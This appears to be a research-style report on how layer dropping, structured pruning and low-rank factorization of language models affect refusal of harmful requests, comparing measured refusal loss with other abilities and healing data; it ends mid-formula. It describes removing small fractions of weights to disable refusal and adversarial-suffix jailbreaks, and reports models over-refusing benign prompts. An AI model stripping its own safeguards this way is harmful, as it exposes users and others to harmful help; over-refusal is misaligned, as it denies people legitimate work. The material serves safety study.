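# Refusal behavior after layer dropping, structured pruning and low-rank factorization of language models

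## How layers, channels and ranks are removed, and how refusal is measured

Structural compression shrinks a trained language model by removing entire layers, attention heads or channels within a layer, or by using low-rank factorization to remove part of the content of each large weight matrix. The aim is to reduce the memory and computation the model needs. Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh (2026), in *TriSP*, put the memory for a model of 7 billion parameters at about 13 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit precision. Other ways of shrinking a model leave its architecture unchanged. Quantization stores every weight with fewer bits, and unstructured pruning sets scattered individual weights to zero, which saves time only with specialized software. A structurally compressed model is a smaller model of the ordinary kind, so it runs faster on ordinary hardware.

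Most chat models refuse some requests, as they should when someone asks for help with a poisoning. Researchers usually use general text to decide which parts of a model to remove, then evaluate the result with general tests of language and knowledge. Refusal may not survive as well as scores on those tests, so it needs to be measured separately.

### Inside a transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023 that pruning researchers still use as a test bed, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it:

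xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the vector that enters layer i, and fᵢ is the layer's whole computation. The running sum, called the residual stream, ends as the token's starting vector plus 32 contributions, one per layer. Deleting a layer removes one term from this sum, but the next layer still receives a vector of the right shape, so the model can still run.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which add to the residual stream in turn. The attention heads carry information from one token to another. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer, each with 128 channels. The MLP works on each token separately, and in the same model it expands the token's 4,096 numbers into 11,008 channels, which many papers call neurons. Each part ends in a matrix that maps its channels back onto the residual stream, called the output projection in attention and the down projection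 in the MLP.

One attention head has 4 × 128 × 4,096 weights, about 2.1 million, and one MLP channel has 3 × 4,096, or 12,288. Removing a head therefore removes as many weights as removing about 171 MLP channels. A whole layer has about 202 million weights, 3% of the model.

A model first learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, which doesn't specifically teach it to decline requests. Developers then train it on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, which makes it likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) credit this alignment training for the tendency of Llama 2's chat versions to withhold private data.

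### Depth pruning

Depth pruning deletes whole layers. If layer 14 is removed, the output of layer 13 passes straight to layer 15. Later methods for choosing which layers to drop follow two papers from March 2024.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer by its Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between the vector entering the layer and the vector leaving it:

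BIᵢ = 1 − average of [ (xᵢ · xᵢ₊₁) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xᵢ₊₁‖) ]

The dot is the inner product and ‖x‖ is the length of the vector. The average runs over all tokens in a sample of text, called the calibration data, which most of the methods below also need. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a layer that barely changes the stream's direction scores close to zero. Men and colleagues ran unlabeled text from a collection of books through the model, recorded the vectors at every layer, sorted the layers by score and deleted the lowest-scoring ones.

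Suppose a layer adds a vector at right angles to the stream and one tenth as long. The cosine between the stream before and after the layer is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, so the Block Influence is about 0.005. If the added vector were half as long as the stream, the score would be about 0.106. The score measures only how much the layer changes the stream's direction, not how later layers use the added vector. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), who also prune by similarity in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, caution that two layers with very similar hidden states do not necessarily perform the same function.

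Low scores in the deeper layers also come partly from the architecture. In the common design, where each layer rescales its input before using it, the length of the stream grows roughly with the square root of depth while each layer's contribution stays about the same size. Later layers therefore change the stream's direction less. Men and colleagues derive this for randomly initialized networks and observe the same high similarity in trained ones. The last layer is an exception, and removing it does a lot of damage.

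(A warning for anyone who compares papers: Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRUNE&COMP*, print Block Influence without the "one minus". In their version a high score marks a redundant layer.)

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked instead for a contiguous span of layers to cut. For a span of n layers beginning at layer s, they computed the angular distance between what goes in and what comes out:

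d(s, n) = (1/π) · arccos [ (xₛ · xₛ₊ₙ) / (‖xₛ‖ ‖xₛ₊ₙ‖) ]

The procedure uses the last token's vector in each sequence, since only that vector can depend on the whole sequence, and averages the distance over many sequences. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for opposite ones. For a fixed n, the procedure finds the starting layer s with the smallest distance, deletes layers s to s + n − 1, and feeds the old input of layer s into layer s + n.

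The two criteria can disagree when neighboring layers turn the residual stream in opposite directions, because each layer would have a high Block Influence but the pair would have a small angular distance. Gromov and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, deleting the deepest layers except the final one. It performed badly without further training, but after some training it nearly matched choosing layers by angular distance.

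### Width pruning

Width pruning keeps every layer but makes it narrower. To remove an MLP channel, an engineer deletes the rows that compute it in two matrices and the matching column of the down projection. To remove an attention head, the engineer deletes all 128 of its channels at once from the query, key, value and output matrices.

The choice of what to delete often rests on a score that *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced for single weights under the name Wanda: the size of the weight times the size of the activation it multiplies. Le, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Pruning*, give the version that adds these products up over a whole channel:

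scoreₖ = Σᵢ |Wᵢₖ| · ‖Xₖ‖

W is the output projection or the down projection, k is the channel, and i runs over the entries of the residual stream that the channel feeds. ‖Xₖ‖ is the overall size of the channel's activation on the calibration data. Kara laouar and colleagues average over i instead of summing, and combine the result with a second term that measures how strongly the model's prediction error depends on the channel's weights. They then standardize the scores within each layer, so that one cutoff can apply to the whole model, and score each head by the average score of its channels.

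Suppose one channel has weights that add up to 8 and an activation size of 1, and another has weights that add up to 2 and an activation size of 10. Their scores are 8 and 20, so the first channel is removed despite its larger weights. Its score would still be 8 even if it were very active on requests for weapons, because activation size is measured only on the calibration text.

The choice of calibration data makes a large difference even for ordinary language. Le and colleagues report a test in which 40% of Llama-2-7B was removed using a related channel score, based on how much activations fluctuate. The pruned model reached a perplexity of 18.5 (lower is better) when the calibration text came from the same source as the test text, Wikipedia articles, and 38.9 when it was general web text.

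### Low-rank factorization

Low-rank factorization deletes no layer, head or channel. It replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner matrices. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix W as a sum of simple components in order of size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component maps one input direction (v) to one output direction (u), scaled by its singular value σ. Truncated SVD keeps only the r components with the largest singular values. By a classical theorem, no other matrix of rank r is closer to W in total squared error.

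The number of parameters saved depends on the shape of the matrix. A matrix with n rows and m columns has nm parameters, and its two thin replacements at rank r have r(n + m) in total. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 1,024, the replacements have 8,388,608, or half as many. At rank 2,048, they have as many as the original, so factorization saves nothing even though it discards half the components. *SkipCat* (2025) gives the general rule that plain factorization of a square matrix reduces the parameter count only below half the full rank. Rectangular matrices break even at a higher fraction of full rank. For Llama-2-7B's 4,096 by 11,008 MLP matrices, the break-even rank is about 2,985 out of 4,096.

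So even a modest reduction in size means dropping a large share of the components. The dropped components have the smallest singular values, but they can still matter if the inputs that reach them are large. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) explains the usual remedy, which comes from a method called SVD-LLM. Before decomposing W, the method multiplies it by a matrix computed from activations on calibration data, and it undoes the multiplication afterwards. The singular values then measure error in the layer's output rather than in its weights. Output error is usually better to minimize, but this approach makes the result depend on the calibration text, as in width pruning.

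Asante and colleagues measure compression by the share of the sum of all singular values that a model keeps. A matrix at 70% by that measure does not necessarily have 70% of its original parameters.

### Healing

After a cut, the remaining layers receive inputs somewhat different from those they had in training. Healing is a short training run that repairs this mismatch. Gromov and colleagues healed their models on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. They froze the pruned model's weights at 4-bit precision and trained only small additional matrices called low-rank adapters. These adapters add corrections to the existing matrices, whereas low-rank factorization replaces the matrices to shrink the model. Other researchers use far fewer tokens to heal their models. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) used 1 million tokens for models of one to two billion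 parameters.

Healing can hide differences between methods of choosing which layers to remove. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that, with a quarter of the layers removed, healed models scored nearly the same on its tasks regardless of which layers were chosen, and random selection was competitive. With half the layers removed, the choice mattered again. Healed models had a normalized average of 42.2% when the layers were chosen by task accuracy, 31.2% when chosen by cosine similarity, and 20.5% when chosen at random.

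The content of the healing data also matters, perhaps a great deal for refusal. Web text contains few examples of an assistant declining a request. Kara laouar and colleagues healed on 25,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Dhoka and colleagues included harmful prompts mixed with harmless ones, and used the unpruned model to generate the answers. A healed model's refusal rate therefore reflects both the cut and the healing data, and only a measurement before healing can separate their effects.

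### Why the usual tests are perplexity and multiple choice

Researchers usually judge depth pruning by perplexity and multiple-choice benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. Yun and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.7 on web text for the unpruned Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 8.7 equally likely tokens. Multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, which covers dozens of school and professional subjects, compare the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, so the model does not have to write anything.

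Perplexity and benchmark accuracy take little compute, can be measured automatically and are easy to compare with earlier papers. They also work on base models, which have had no refusal training. Dhoka and colleagues observe that most work on depth pruning and recovery reports one or the other. Current papers still do. Yun and colleagues, for example, use perplexity on three text collections and accuracy on nine benchmarks.

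A pruned model can do well on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and still be poor at generating text. When Men and colleagues removed 9 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, its MMLU score slipped from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, a summarization test, fell from 19.4 to 0.67. They suspect that errors accumulate as the model generates text. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B's MMLU score held up until 40% to 50% of the layers were gone, even when the model had to write out its reasoning first, but its score on grade-school math problems fell with any amount of pruning. They take this as early evidence that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge.

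The model also has to write refusals, and to do so for some requests but not others. A steady MMLU score is not direct evidence that it can still do either.

### Measuring refusal

Measuring refusal requires two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model helps with. Many papers report a version of it as attack success rate or unsafe-response rate. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

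Neither harmful compliance nor over-refusal means much alone, because a model can reach zero harmful compliance by refusing everything and zero over-refusal by refusing nothing. The refusal gap combines the two by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless requests from the refusal rate on harmful ones. Some papers report a balanced score, which is the average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones. This score equals one half plus half the gap, so it carries the same information.

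| Model | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Refusal gap | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Refuses nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, unpruned | 97% | 51% | 46 points | 0.73 |

Dhoka and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 100 unsafe and 100 benign prompts from the XSTest benchmark. It refused 97% of the unsafe prompts, which alone would suggest that it is very safe, but it also refused half of the benign ones.

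To compare the loss of refusal with the loss of other abilities, researchers use retention: the compressed model's score divided by the original model's score on the same test. This works well for tests where a model that knows nothing scores zero, such as math problems with free-form answers. It flatters the compressed model on tests where guessing earns points. Chance-corrected retention first subtracts from both scores what an uninformative answerer would get:

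(compressed score − floor) / (original score − floor)

The floor is 0.25 for a test with four options, such as MMLU. It is 0.5 for the balanced refusal score, because a model that refuses everything, refuses nothing or refuses at random scores 0.5.

Suppose a model's balanced score falls from 0.83 to 0.62. Raw retention is 0.62/0.83, or about 75%, which understates the loss because both scores include the 0.5 floor. The original model scored 0.33 above the floor and the compressed one scores 0.12 above it, so corrected retention is 0.12/0.33, or about 36%. Equivalently, the refusal gap shrinks from 66 points to 24, so the model has lost nearly two thirds of its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The example is close to the results for a pruned Llama-3.2-1B, for which Dhoka and colleagues report 75% raw and 39% corrected retention; the small difference comes from rounding.

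Corrected retention is noisy when the original score is near chance level, because the denominator is then tiny. The same Llama model scored 0.32 on MMLU before pruning, only 0.07 above chance, on a test of 300 questions. Three more right answers after pruning would raise its corrected retention by about 14 percentage points. The correction can't be applied to a paper that reports only harmful compliance, because a refusal rate on harmful prompts has no natural chance level without the refusal rate on harmless prompts.

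Heavy compression can also damage a model so badly that it writes gibberish. Dhoka and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if its first 300 characters contain one of 27 stock phrases. Their method agreed with a human labeler on 92% of 240 answers, but any such rule counts gibberish as compliance, which raises the measured rate of harmful compliance. A grader who checks whether the answer gives real help with the harmful request would count the same gibberish as safe, like a refusal. The same broken model can therefore look dangerous in one paper and safe in another, unless researchers count incoherent answers separately.

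## Three views of what structural compression does to refusal

Researchers who find weaker refusals in compressed models disagree about the cause, and others find stronger refusals. Most of their explanations fit one of three views: selective loss, shared loss or conditional loss. The names and grouping are this report's own. Researchers usually argue for one part of a view while working on something else, and some results fit two views. Much of the evidence comes from related techniques, such as unstructured pruning, because few papers have measured refusal after structural compression.

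### Selective loss

According to the first view, refusal depends on a few parts of the model that do little else. Pruning methods score each part on ordinary text, in which the model never has to refuse anything. The parts needed for refusal therefore score low, and the method removes them first. Accuracy on general tests hardly changes, because those tests don't use these parts either.

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) disabled refusal in Llama 2's chat models by removing under 3% of the weights, which supports the first step of the argument. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to channels and protect from pruning those most active on harmful prompts.

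A toy example shows how calibration data can hide a channel's importance. Suppose a method must delete one of two MLP channels with equal outgoing weights, and ranks them by mean squared activation. Channel A has an activation of 0.2 on every prompt. Channel B, which the model needs in order to refuse, has an activation of 3 on harmful prompts and 0 on all others.

| Harmful share of calibration prompts | Score of A | Score of B | Channel deleted |
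|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 | 0 | B |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.09 | A |

The break-even share is 0.04/9, or about 0.44%. One harmful prompt in a calibration set of 128 would be enough to save B.

Scores used in practice can delete B even at a 1% share. Squaring favors channels that are rarely but strongly active. If the method averaged plain activations instead, B would score 0.03 at a 1% share, against 0.2 for A, and would need a share of almost 7% to survive. Most methods also pool over tokens rather than prompts. If B were active on only 5% of the tokens in a harmful prompt, its mean square at a 1% share would be 0.0045, and the method would delete it.

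The same argument applies to layers. Suppose one layer adds a vector at right angles to the residual stream and half its length on harmful prompts (a Block Influence of 0.106), and adds nothing on other prompts. A second layer adds a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the stream on every prompt (0.005). If 1% of the calibration prompts are harmful, the first layer scores about 0.001 on average and is removed first. Harmful prompts would have to make up nearly 5% of the calibration set for it to outrank the second. In low-rank factorization guided by activations, dropping a direction that the calibration text never uses adds nothing to the measured error.

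Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, explain why Wanda's score behaves this way. The score approximates how much deleting a weight would change one layer's output on the calibration data, so it favors weights used heavily on that data. They add that small errors in each layer's output don't guarantee that the whole model still computes the same thing.

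Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran what amounts to a test of the blind spot. They used Wanda to zero half the weights of two chat models, once with harmful requests and refusals as calibration data and once with ordinary instructions from which they had filtered out anything related to safety. They then counted how many of 100 harmful requests each model failed to refuse:

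| Model | Calibration data | Plain request | Request with adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Unpruned | 16% | 9% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusals | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-3-8B | Unpruned | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary instructions | 4% | 13% |

The calibration data made little difference on plain requests. When requests included an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimized to defeat refusal, both models lost more refusals if the calibration data contained none, as expected from the blind-spot argument. The two columns are not directly comparable because the plain requests lacked the usual chat formatting.

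If selective loss is the general rule, harmful compliance should rise at cuts that barely reduce accuracy. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, found this pattern in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They used about two thirds of the usual number of experts per token, which speeds up the model without deleting any of it, and wrapped each harmful request in a jailbreak, a text that tells the model not to refuse. Harmful compliance rose from 46.6% to 65.0% on Qwen1.5-MoE, by 9.5 percentage points on OLMoE and by 6.6 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, make a similar claim about models that reuse one block of layers several times.

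These results support the prediction better than the proposed mechanism. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called the router ranks the experts separately for each token, so the ranking uses no calibration text. Refusal can evidently weaken with little loss of accuracy even without a calibration blind spot.

When Potraghloo and colleagues ran all experts for the prompt and the first generated token, and fewer experts afterwards, at most 0.9 points of the increase remained. The damage therefore happens mainly while the model processes the request and begins its reply. The usual calibration text, passages from books or web pages, mostly contains no requests or replies. This makes it more plausible that other compression methods calibrated on such text miss damage to refusal.

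If refusal depends on a few parts of a model, putting those parts back after pruning should restore refusal. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) describes a way to do this for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The method restores the pruned neurons that matter most for refusing and still have some general use.

The most direct evidence against the first view also comes from a vision-language model. Elluru and colleagues identified the 30 components of LLaVA-v1.6-13B that seemed to matter most for refusal and pruned half the weights in them. The model then gave a coherent refusal to 32.5% of harmful requests, down from 39.0%. Pruning random sets of 30 components instead gave an average of 32.6%, so in this model at least, the components that looked critical were no more necessary for refusal than randomly chosen ones.

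### Shared loss

The second view is that refusal is one more use of a model's general abilities. To refuse a request for five steps to commit a fraud, an example from Wei and colleagues, a model has to understand that the person wants a set of steps, recognize that fraud is illegal and harmful, and write a reply that declines. Damage to any of these abilities can damage refusal. Wei and colleagues also found that removing the weights with the highest safety scores, without sparing those that general tasks need, severely reduced accuracy as well. This suggests that refusal and ordinary language use depend on many of the same weights.

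Few researchers argue for this view outright. It is mostly inferred from the order in which abilities break, and generative abilities don't all break together. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing certain layers severely damaged math and coding, while summarization held up fairly well unless the model's text degenerated generally. Pruning also hurt arithmetic even when the model had to produce only the first token of the answer. So math scores fall partly because the model gets worse at arithmetic itself, not just because errors accumulate over a long answer.

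Compression should damage refusal less than math ability, because a refusal can be short and rely on stock phrases, whereas one wrong step can ruin a calculation. Suppose pruning lowers the chance of getting any single step right from 99% to 80%. A calculation with ten independent steps would then succeed 11% of the time instead of 90%, while a refusal that depended on one such step would still succeed 80% of the time.

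The results of Dhoka and colleagues fit this expectation. After they removed layers from four small models, scores on function calling (writing correct calls to software tools) and math fell to 7% or less of their original values. Refusal retention, corrected for chance, was between 29% and 64%.

The same experiment counts against the calibration blind spot as the main cause of lost refusals. Dhoka and colleagues computed Block Influence on 126 examples, a sixth of them from their safety data, which mixed harmful and harmless prompts. Pruning still cut refusal rates on unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%, depending on the model. An absence of harmful prompts cannot explain that loss, although averaging over all 126 examples may have diluted the harmful prompts' influence.

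If shared loss is right, refusal should rise and fall with generative tasks across different cuts, and a model that has stopped refusing should also write worse answers to harmless requests. Elluru and colleagues report mixed evidence on this. They used Wanda to prune LLaVA at several levels and sorted its answers to harmful requests into three groups:

| Weights removed | Coherent refusal | Incoherent answer | Harmful compliance |
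|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

Between the 30% and 50% cuts, the model refused less because it was breaking down, and harmful compliance also fell. Breakdown explains the lighter cut less well, because refusals fell by about seven points and roughly half of the lost refusals became coherent answers that helped with the request.

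The mixture-of-experts results are harder to explain on this view, because Qwen1.5-MoE complied much more often while its MMLU score held up. A defender could reasonably reply that MMLU is a poor measure of generation, but settling the matter would then require a comparison with generative tasks.

### Conditional loss

On the third view, whether refusal or capability degrades first depends on the rule that selects what to remove, the calibration data and the healing data. Changing any of these can reverse the order.

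The best evidence that calibration data can have such large effects comes from abilities other than refusal. In 2023, *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* had already concluded that the choice of data can influence a compressed model's performance, and recommended trying several sets. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, show how much an average score can hide. They zeroed 60% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, another unstructured method that uses calibration data, and changed only the 128 text sequences used for calibration. These are the shares of the original scores that the model kept:

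| Calibration data | General language | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 60.7% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| Math problems (MetaMath) | 46.2% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Equal mix of four kinds of text | 59.7% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

Average accuracy on two commonsense tests varied by less than three points across the four calibration sets that Xu and colleagues compared. Someone who looked only at those tests would conclude that the choice of calibration data hardly mattered. Xu and colleagues did not test refusal, but it could plausibly depend on calibration data as code performance did, since ordinary web text contains few refusals and little code.

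The selection rule matters too. With Wanda in place of SparseGPT, switching from web text to the equal mix raised code retention only from 1.3% to 14.7%. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that pruning with a rule designed to target unsafe outputs raised the refusal rate on one test set from 55.7% to 93.2%. Pruning therefore doesn't always reduce refusals, though over-refusal may have risen too.

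Ordinary pruning can also increase or decrease refusal. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) tested Wanda on three chat models with 2,250 jailbreak prompts. Models with enough safety training became more resistant after light pruning, but their resistance fell as pruning became more aggressive. Potraghloo and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose significantly in only three of their nine models, while Moonlight and Qwen3 became safer.

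Differences in how the models weight their experts may partly explain that split. Some mixture-of-experts models rescale the selected experts' weights so that they always add up to the same total. In the others, running fewer experts also shrinks the experts' combined contribution. All three models that became significantly less safe belong to the second group. This can't be the whole explanation, because two other models in that group did not become significantly less safe.

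Results also vary with the data used for healing. Dhoka and colleagues healed the same pruned Qwen2.5-1.5B with two data mixtures of 1 million tokens each. The mixture that included safety data largely restored the original model's behavior, including its over-refusal. After healing with the mixture that had no safety data, the model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of benign ones, compared with 97% and 51% before pruning. Whether this counts as a loss of refusal depends on the measure, because refusal of unsafe prompts fell by almost half while the gap between the two rates barely changed, from 46 points to 44.

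Conditional loss predicts that equal-sized cuts to the same model will affect refusal differently when the data differ, and that some of these differences will be large enough to change whether refusal or capability declines more. The first prediction alone would be too easy to defend, because almost any result depends on conditions to some extent.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing refusal with different abilities. People who argue for selective loss tend to compare it with multiple-choice accuracy, while those who argue for shared loss compare it with performance on generative tasks. Both can be right about the same model. Dhoka and colleagues tested four models, and after pruning, one of them, SmolLM2-1.7B, kept 68% of its knowledge score and 29% of its refusal score, both corrected for chance, but only 6% of its math score.

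The effect of calibration data doesn't separate all three views either. Selective loss and conditional loss both imply that harmful prompts in the calibration data should help preserve refusal, so Chhabra and Khalili's results fit both. With ordinary calibration data, selective loss implies that refusal should suffer more than accuracy in most models, while conditional loss allows either to suffer more, depending on the model or method.

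Four questions would do more to tell the views apart:

- Does removing the parts with the lowest redundancy scores hurt refusal more than removing random parts of the same size, once both cuts have cost the same amount of accuracy?
- When a compressed model stops refusing, does it give competent help with harmful requests, or does it answer everything badly?
- At a fixed cut size, how much refusal do harmful prompts in the calibration data save, and which other abilities pay for it?
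- With ordinary calibration data and no healing, does refusal fall further than accuracy in nearly every model, or only in some?

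## Removing whole layers: refusal compared with task scores

Removing layers from a small chat model without further training harms its refusals less than its math and about as much as its instruction following. How refusal compares with multiple-choice knowledge varies by model. Whether refusal "breaks first" therefore depends largely on which test it is compared with.

Dhoka and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they measured refusal and five other abilities in the same pruned models, and again after healing. Two other papers cover larger models, but their refusal results are harder to interpret. In one, the pruned models mostly repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. In the other, the pruned models may never have learned to refuse.

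### Six abilities in four small models

Dhoka and colleagues pruned the instruction-tuned versions of four open models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They removed layers with low Block Influence but always kept the first layer. They chose how many layers to remove from each model so that its abilities would be damaged but still measurable. Removing 4 of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers left five of the six abilities no better than chance, so they removed 2 instead. Their results allow comparisons between abilities within a model, but comparisons between models are riskier because one model may simply have been pruned less severely.

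They tested refusal on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones in similar words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The other tests covered:

- knowledge (MMLU)
- grade-school math (GSM8K)
- instruction following (IFEval, where a program checks requirements such as length or format)
- structured output (writing data in the JSON format to fit a given template)
- function calling

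Pruning cut refusals of unsafe prompts to 29–51%, depending on the model. The table gives retention for the balanced refusal score and for knowledge.

| Model | Layers removed | Refusal, raw | Refusal, corrected for chance | Knowledge, raw | Knowledge, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 75% | 39% | 76% | −5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 80% | 37% | 57% | 24% |
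| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 77% | 29% | 87% | 68% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 85% | 64% | 72% | 9% |

The raw figures overstate how well both abilities survive pruning. After correction, refusal declined more than knowledge in SmolLM2 and less in the other three models. Llama's corrected knowledge figure is negative because the pruned model scored slightly below chance.

Two of those three comparisons are weak evidence, because Llama and OLMo scored only 7 and 11 points above chance on MMLU even before pruning. That leaves Qwen, which retained slightly more of its refusal than of its knowledge, and SmolLM2, which retained much less. Even SmolLM2's larger difference is uncertain. With 100 prompts of each kind, its refusal gap after pruning was about 14 points, with a margin of error of about 13, so its corrected refusal retention could be anywhere from near zero to about 55%. The matching range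 for knowledge is roughly 40% to 100%. Qwen's smaller difference is well within the margin of error.

The other four abilities give a clearer picture. These tests have no chance floor, so raw and corrected retention are the same.

| Model | Refusal, corrected | Instruction following | Structured output | Math | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39% | 43% | 6% | 7% | 0% |
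| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37% | 20% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 29% | 33% | 21% | 6% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 64% | 66% | 49% | 2% | 4% |

Refusal survived much better than math or function calling in every model, partly because the math and function-calling tests are stricter. Function calls, unlike refusals, must follow a strict format. Pruned Llama wrote a function call that a program could read for only 6% of the prompts, and pruned Qwen never did.

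Instruction following is the closest match to refusal. The share retained differs by no more than 4 percentage points in three of the four models, and in Qwen more of the refusal behavior was retained. Both tasks require the model to work out what a request asks for and write ordinary text in response. The shared-loss view would predict this match, but four models with margins of error of 10 points or more can't establish it.

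Dhoka and colleagues also ranked the six abilities from most to least damaged in each model, using scores corrected for chance. By average rank, function calling was damaged most (1.6), followed by math (2.1), structured output (3.3), knowledge (3.8), refusal (5.0) and instruction following (5.3). The rankings were only moderately similar across the four models. They had matched closely before the correction, partly because the chance floors raised the knowledge and refusal scores in every model.

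Lighter cuts also damaged math first. Removing only 4 of Qwen's 28 layers reduced function calling to 0% of its original score and math to 1%. Removing a single layer from Llama reduced its math score to 35%, while every other ability kept at least 75% of its raw score. For refusal, however, keeping 75% of the raw score on this model would mean keeping only about 37% after correction, so this result doesn't rule out a substantial loss of refusal.

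### What replaced the lost refusals

A fall in refusals of unsafe prompts can mean two things. The model may have become worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, or it may tell them apart as well as before and refuse less readily. The refusal gap, which follows from the balanced scores, helps to distinguish these:

| Model | Gap before pruning | Gap after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66 points | about 25 |
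| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46 points | about 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 48 points | about 14 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 70 points | about 45 |

No pruned model refused more than 51% of the unsafe prompts. Pruned Qwen's refusal rates for unsafe and harmless prompts differed by 17 points, so it can have refused at most 34% of the harmless ones, down from 51% before pruning. It refused fewer prompts of both kinds and distinguished between them much less. Pruned OLMo's rates differed by about 45 points, so it still refused at least 44% of unsafe prompts and at most about 7% of harmless ones. It refused many fewer prompts than before pruning, but most of those it still refused were unsafe.

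These results don't show that the pruned models gave useful help with harmful requests. Dhoka and colleagues did not judge whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, and because the models scored near zero on math and function calling, many of those answers may well have been poor or garbled. The phrase list the researchers used to detect refusals also missed 12% of those that a human labeler found. If pruned models word their refusals more oddly than intact ones, the measured drop in refusals is too large.

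XSTest consists of short, direct English questions, so it doesn't measure how the pruned models respond to jailbreaks. Dhoka and colleagues also used only one pruning criterion, on models that are small even for phones and laptops.

### How healing data changes refusal

Dhoka and colleagues healed the pruned models on examples from six pools. Five pools each targeted one of the abilities other than knowledge, and the sixth held general instructions. The harmful prompts in the safety pool came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset. The unpruned models wrote the answers, so training on this pool taught each pruned model to refuse the prompts that the original had refused.

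They compared several ways to divide the healing budget among the pools. One gave each pool an equal share. Another gave more to the most damaged abilities, measured by raw retention. A third used a planner that ran 21 short trials, forecast how much each pool would help, and divided the budget accordingly. On Qwen, the planner allocated none of the budget to the safety pool.

These are the results for Qwen:

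| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refuses unsafe | Refuses harmless | Gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 97% | 51% | 46 | 1.9 |
| Pruned, not healed | 29–51% | 12–34% | 17 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Equal shares, 1 million tokens | 99% | 59% | 40 | 2.1 |
| Equal shares, 4.48 million tokens | 98% | 52% | 46 | 2.0 |
| Shares by damage, 1 million tokens | 68% | 9% | 59 | 1.8 |
| Planner, no safety data, 1 million tokens | 50% | 6% | 44 | 1.6 |

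(The refusal rates on unsafe prompts for the equal-share and damage-based mixes follow from the balanced scores and may be off by a point. The ranges for the pruned model are the limits that its gap and the results for all four models allow.)

The last column is a standard measure from signal detection theory, the sensitivity index:

d′ = z(refusal rate on unsafe prompts) − z(refusal rate on harmless prompts)

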